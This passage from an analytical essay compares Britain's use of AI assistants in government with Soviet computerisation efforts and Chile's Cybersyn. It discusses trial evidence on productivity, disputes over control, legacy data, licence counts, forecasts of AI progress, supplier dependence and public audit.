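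| Central Bank of Ireland | 143 staff | Colleagues picked at random to work without AI | Documents: 17 per cent better, 34 per cent faster. Data: 12 per cent worse, no faster |
| Brazilian control office | One office | Its own earlier records | Backlog cleared, warning notices up 664 per cent |

AI assistants help officials read and write faster, but how much a department gains is less certain. Even a saving of 26 minutes a day is only about 6 per cent of working time, whereas the automation part of Britain's £45 billion savings estimate assumed 31 per cent. Work and Pensions staff said they spent the time they saved on other things, such as planning and project delivery, which may well be useful but doesn't reduce the wage bill.

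Australia's government has the same difficulty with its own Copilot trial. In *Methodological limitations*, the Digital Transformation Agency concedes that the trial relied on users' estimates of their own productivity. Agencies also started at different times and with different versions of the product.

All the British trials of AI assistants used systems from late 2024, which current ones far surpass. The results are therefore a poor guide to what AI could do in the same offices today, but they are more useful for understanding how governments measure it.

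### Who controls the data and the systems

Starovsky, the head of the Soviet statistical agency, openly opposed a network that would have let officials bypass his figures. Britain has a milder version of this contest over control. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, describes how the Cabinet Office ran the adoption of AI in government while DSIT, the technology department, ran AI policy for everyone else. A draft strategy for AI in the public sector did not state which of them was responsible for it. The government put both jobs in DSIT in 2024, but the committee's MPs were "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments.

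Anatoly Kitov and Viktor Glushkov had the same worry, and each asked for a body with power over the agencies. The British government did the opposite when it decided to abolish DSIT. According to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers then did not explain who would lead the work. They also could not publish each department's annual spending on digital projects, because their financial systems do not allow it. The public sector as a whole spends about £26 billion. A DSIT director-general had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was "serious fragmentation" in this spending.

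Sharing data is also a problem. The think tank Reform told the Public Accounts Committee that government bodies were too averse to risk to share it, and DSIT wanted them to consider the public's collective interest. But bodies that hold personal records have legal and ethical reasons to be careful, whereas Starovsky's agency was mainly protecting its own position.

The evidence therefore suggests that the Soviet pattern is recurring in a weaker form, for a technical reason. Glushkov's network was of little use unless every ministry joined, so any one of them could hold it up, whereas a British department can buy an AI assistant without asking anyone else. Systems that combine records from several departments, for instance to detect fraud, still need those departments to agree, and rivalry between them could obstruct such systems.

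This judgement may have to change when more records become available. Historians learned how the Soviet agencies fought one another from Gosplan's files and Glushkov's memoirs, years later. Most British government papers stay closed for about twenty years, and officials giving evidence to MPs rarely criticise one another's departments.

### Poor data without the Soviet motive

Bad data is a serious problem again, this time mostly because of outdated computer systems. DSIT estimated that 28 per cent of central government's computer systems in 2024 were "legacy" systems, meaning, for example, that the supplier no longer supports them or nobody can update them. Of 87 government bodies that answered a survey by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, 62 per cent named access to good data as a barrier to using AI. Of the 72 riskiest old systems that the government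 had singled out for repair, 21 still had no funding for it. DSIT also found that budgets favour new programmes over the upkeep of existing ones, and money for repairs had too often gone elsewhere.

The auditors have also found problems with financial records, which make savings harder to measure. The Global Government Forum's *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams* quotes their criticism of "weaknesses in getting the basics of financial data and reporting right".

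Most of these failings come from neglect. Soviet factory directors gained from false figures, which brought them easier plans and more steel, but a department has nothing to gain from a database that nobody can read and no reason to resist a repair if someone else pays.

The Soviet motive is most likely to reappear in reports of savings, because every British department now has a savings target to meet. R. I. Zabotina found that Soviet enterprises in a similar position reported the planned effect of a computer as the actual one. A department could do the same without meaning to mislead, by multiplying the minutes staff say they save in a survey by their salaries. None of the audits described here has found a department doing this, but the final year of the targets is still some way off.

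Public sector staff may be developing some ability to use AI that their organisations have not recognised. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. In Britain 55 per cent had used generative AI, which produces text or images, but only 36 per cent said their organisation had adopted any AI. In the European Union countries the figures were 65 and 19 per cent. Among users, 79 per cent thought AI had made them more productive, and 29 per cent said it had raised what was expected of them.

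A worker who finishes early with AI and keeps quiet about it behaves rather like a Soviet manager who hides spare capacity because he expects next year's target to rise. The survey did not cover whether people concealed their use, and many may have had no one to tell. Either way, managers who do not know who is using AI cannot tell what it has changed.

### Counting licences

Official publicity now counts AI users in almost the same way that Soviet officials counted installations. The Government Digital Service reported an "adoption rate" of 83 per cent at the peak of the Copilot trial, but it counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days as an active user.

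Microsoft, the supplier, repeated the results with fewer reservations. Its *What happens when you give 20,000 people Copilot* presents the 1,130 years of work as evidence that AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast" (return on investment). Soyuzsistemprom, the Soviet association that installed enterprise systems, had also helped define the gains its customers reported.

Contrary evidence appeared sooner with AI than with the Soviet systems. Two months after the government announced the 26-minute saving, one of its own departments published an evaluation that found no evidence of higher productivity. Soviet specialists also wrote candid criticism, but much of it came out in the 1980s, when ministries had been installing the systems for well over a decade.

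People also want these tools, which was seldom true of the Soviet systems. Soviet managers had good reasons to let others adopt new systems first. The share of British public sector workers using generative AI rose from 22 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2025. These figures come from people who answer online surveys for pay, and Esnaashari and colleagues warn that they may be keener on technology than most. But the gap between private use and official adoption is too wide for that to explain all of it. A count of government licences is a bad measure of results, but here it probably understates use.

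### Computers that can do the work

The comparison with the Soviet Union is weakest on technology. When Aksel Berg promised continuous optimal planning in 1962, no computer could have done it, and predictions that the technology would disappoint proved right for decades.

Predictions of that kind about AI have mostly been wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI specialists also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he forecast that models would solve only 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

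Forecasters did better over a shorter period. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the median forecasts for that year with what happened. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low for a test of computer security.

Todd also found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow reached the right answer about Soviet cybernetics by discounting the claims of people who stood to gain from them, but a reader who discounted AI companies' claims in the same way in 2025 would have expected too little of AI.

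The British assumption that AI could do all routine office work was careless, but the technology has been getting closer to that ever since. Nothing similar happened with OGAS. The Irish trial, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than a spreadsheet, is also a poor guide to how current models would perform.

How much AI's technical advances matter depends on why the Soviet network failed, which historians still dispute. AI removes a large part of the problem if Alexey Safronov is right to stress weak machines and software, but better computers would have changed little if Benjamin Peters is right that rival agencies were the cause. AI can also help expose dishonest figures by finding inconsistencies, but it cannot make one department open its records to another.

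Yvonne Gallagher of Britain's National Audit Office describes a similar division in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (Gallagher, 2026). She says departments are moving from experiments to everyday use, but outdated systems are holding them back. AI may help to replace those systems, because the work is largely programming and programmers reported some of the biggest savings from AI. If rewriting an old system becomes cheap enough, departments may finally do it.

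### Suppliers, auditors and courts

Soviet ministries depended on state factories for computers and could not switch to a competitor. British departments buy products that companies have developed at their own expense and sell to millions of other customers. A department can try a product for three months and stop, whereas Glushkov wanted 5 billion roubles before his project produced its first results.

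The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thinks the British government is "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few large companies. One is Palantir, the American company that supplies the National Health Service's Federated Data Platform. MPs called on ministers to use a break clause to leave the contract. Ministers neither agreed nor refused, but promised a strategy on such dependence. Soviet agencies fought each other for control of data, whereas a British department could lose some control of its data to a company without any such fight.

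Public audit is a clearer advantage. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025, the government replied in July and September, and DSIT's most senior official wrote to the committee in November. UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* lists all of these documents for anyone to read. The National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI strategy* commits the NAO to independent checks on how public bodies use AI and to challenging poor value for money. In July 2026 the NAO told the Cabinet Office and the Treasury to improve their guidance on workforce planning, which Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'*, connects to the £45 billion. The Soviet public had no comparable way to question Glushkov's figures, although Garbuzov, the finance minister, could do so in a closed meeting.

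Audits do not always produce an answer, as the missing spending figures show. By January 2025 government bodies had published only 33 records on the website meant to tell the public which algorithms help to make decisions. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes how New York's AI system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud began as an emergency measure and became permanent without any outside intervention. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, independent researchers have repeatedly evaluated a tool that county staff use in child welfare cases. Both places had the freedom to investigate, but it mattered only where people used it. The study treats outside scrutiny as a possible reason why a system meant to help people does not become one that mainly controls them.

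Courts also give citizens a protection that Soviet citizens lacked, but they can be slow. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee includes the Post Office's Horizon accounting system among Britain's digital failures. Courts relied on Horizon's faulty figures to convict people who ran post offices, and judges took many years to begin overturning the convictions. The injustice affected thousands of people. DSIT told MPs in its evidence on AI that a bill then before Parliament would let people challenge automated decisions. That right will help most when people can find out that a machine was involved.

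### Other writers' comparisons

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, makes the more substantial of two published comparisons in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He argues that the Soviet Union could put a man in space yet fell behind in computing because it directed innovation from the centre, at Zelenograd near Moscow, while firms in Silicon Valley tried many ideas at once. Frey sees a similar narrowing now. A few companies dominate AI in the United States, and the Chinese state steers credit and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates.

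Frey's argument is about who invents technology, and a government can be a good or bad customer whoever invents it. The argument may help to explain why Soviet computers were weak. It does not explain why OGAS failed, which was partly because the centre could not make its own agencies cooperate. Frey also cites the poor scores of large language models on a reasoning test, but that evidence has dated quickly, because models from the biggest companies have since improved faster than most people forecast. Market concentration may still raise prices and limit choice, as MPs fear, but so far it hasn't stopped progress.

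Frey's remarks on Chinese officials come closer to the Soviet record. He says they chase crude indicators such as patent counts, which fills the registries with filings of little value. He is writing about patents rather than computers in government offices, but China's targets for the "penetration" of AI agents give officials the same incentive.

The other comparison comes from a blog post, *Deja Vu, All Over Again*, which the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2025) wrote days after Britain published its AI plan. He says the plan reminds him of Cybersyn, which he remembers for its swivel chairs and buttons and its lack of "actual functionality". He calls his views somewhat tongue-in-cheek, but he also makes a serious claim that Cybersyn, OGAS and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project all failed "despite massive government backing".

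That is wrong about both projects in this history. Cybersyn's telex network worked when the government needed it, and the project had only a few dozen people and time on one computer. The Politburo refused Glushkov most of the authority he asked for. The British plan is also mainly an industrial policy, with zones for data centres and support for companies, whereas Cybersyn supervised factories that the state already owned. Von Csefalvay is more convincing when he points out that the American government got the Internet by funding research without trying to manage every step.

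### How much two cases can support

Anyone who looks for features of two famous failures in the present will find some, but plenty of successful projects have also had rival agencies, bad data and boastful press releases. To show that these features cause failure, a historian would need to compare successful and failed projects, and the Soviet and Chilean cases were not chosen for that purpose. The two cases also differ from each other, and a coup ended the Chilean project before anybody could test most of it.

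Two cases are still useful, because even one can disprove a general claim. For instance, the Soviet state spent billions of roubles on computers without getting a national system, so spending alone is not enough. The cases can also show, step by step, how a particular mechanism works, so that an auditor knows what to look for. They cannot show how likely Britain is to miss its target.

Ordinary British experience is a better guide to that. Esnaashari and colleagues cite official statistics showing that public service productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019, a period of continual digital programmes. The total gain over those 22 years was less than 5 per cent. The figure covers successes as well as failures, and comes from the same kind of state that is making the promises. It is limited as a forecast because software in those years could not draft a letter.

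The Soviet project most like today's office assistants was probably the enterprise accounting system rather than OGAS. Enterprise systems did real work and saved some clerical labour, but got credit for much more. An assistant that saves 19 minutes a day fits this description quite well, but an AI agent that handled a whole benefit claim would not. Governments have only begun to find out what such agents can do.

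A comparison like this is also more useful if it can turn out to be wrong. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* pairs each of its claims with a condition, set in advance, that would count against it. The same can be done here:

- On ownership, the British government has promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems. If the taskforce gets the money and the power to make departments cooperate, Britain will have done what the Soviet leadership would not.
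- On data, departments would need to measure the cost of a case before they introduce AI as well as afterwards, which none of the British assistant trials did.
- On counting, the Treasury would have to use measured results in its 2027 spending review and close at least some projects that people like but that save nothing.
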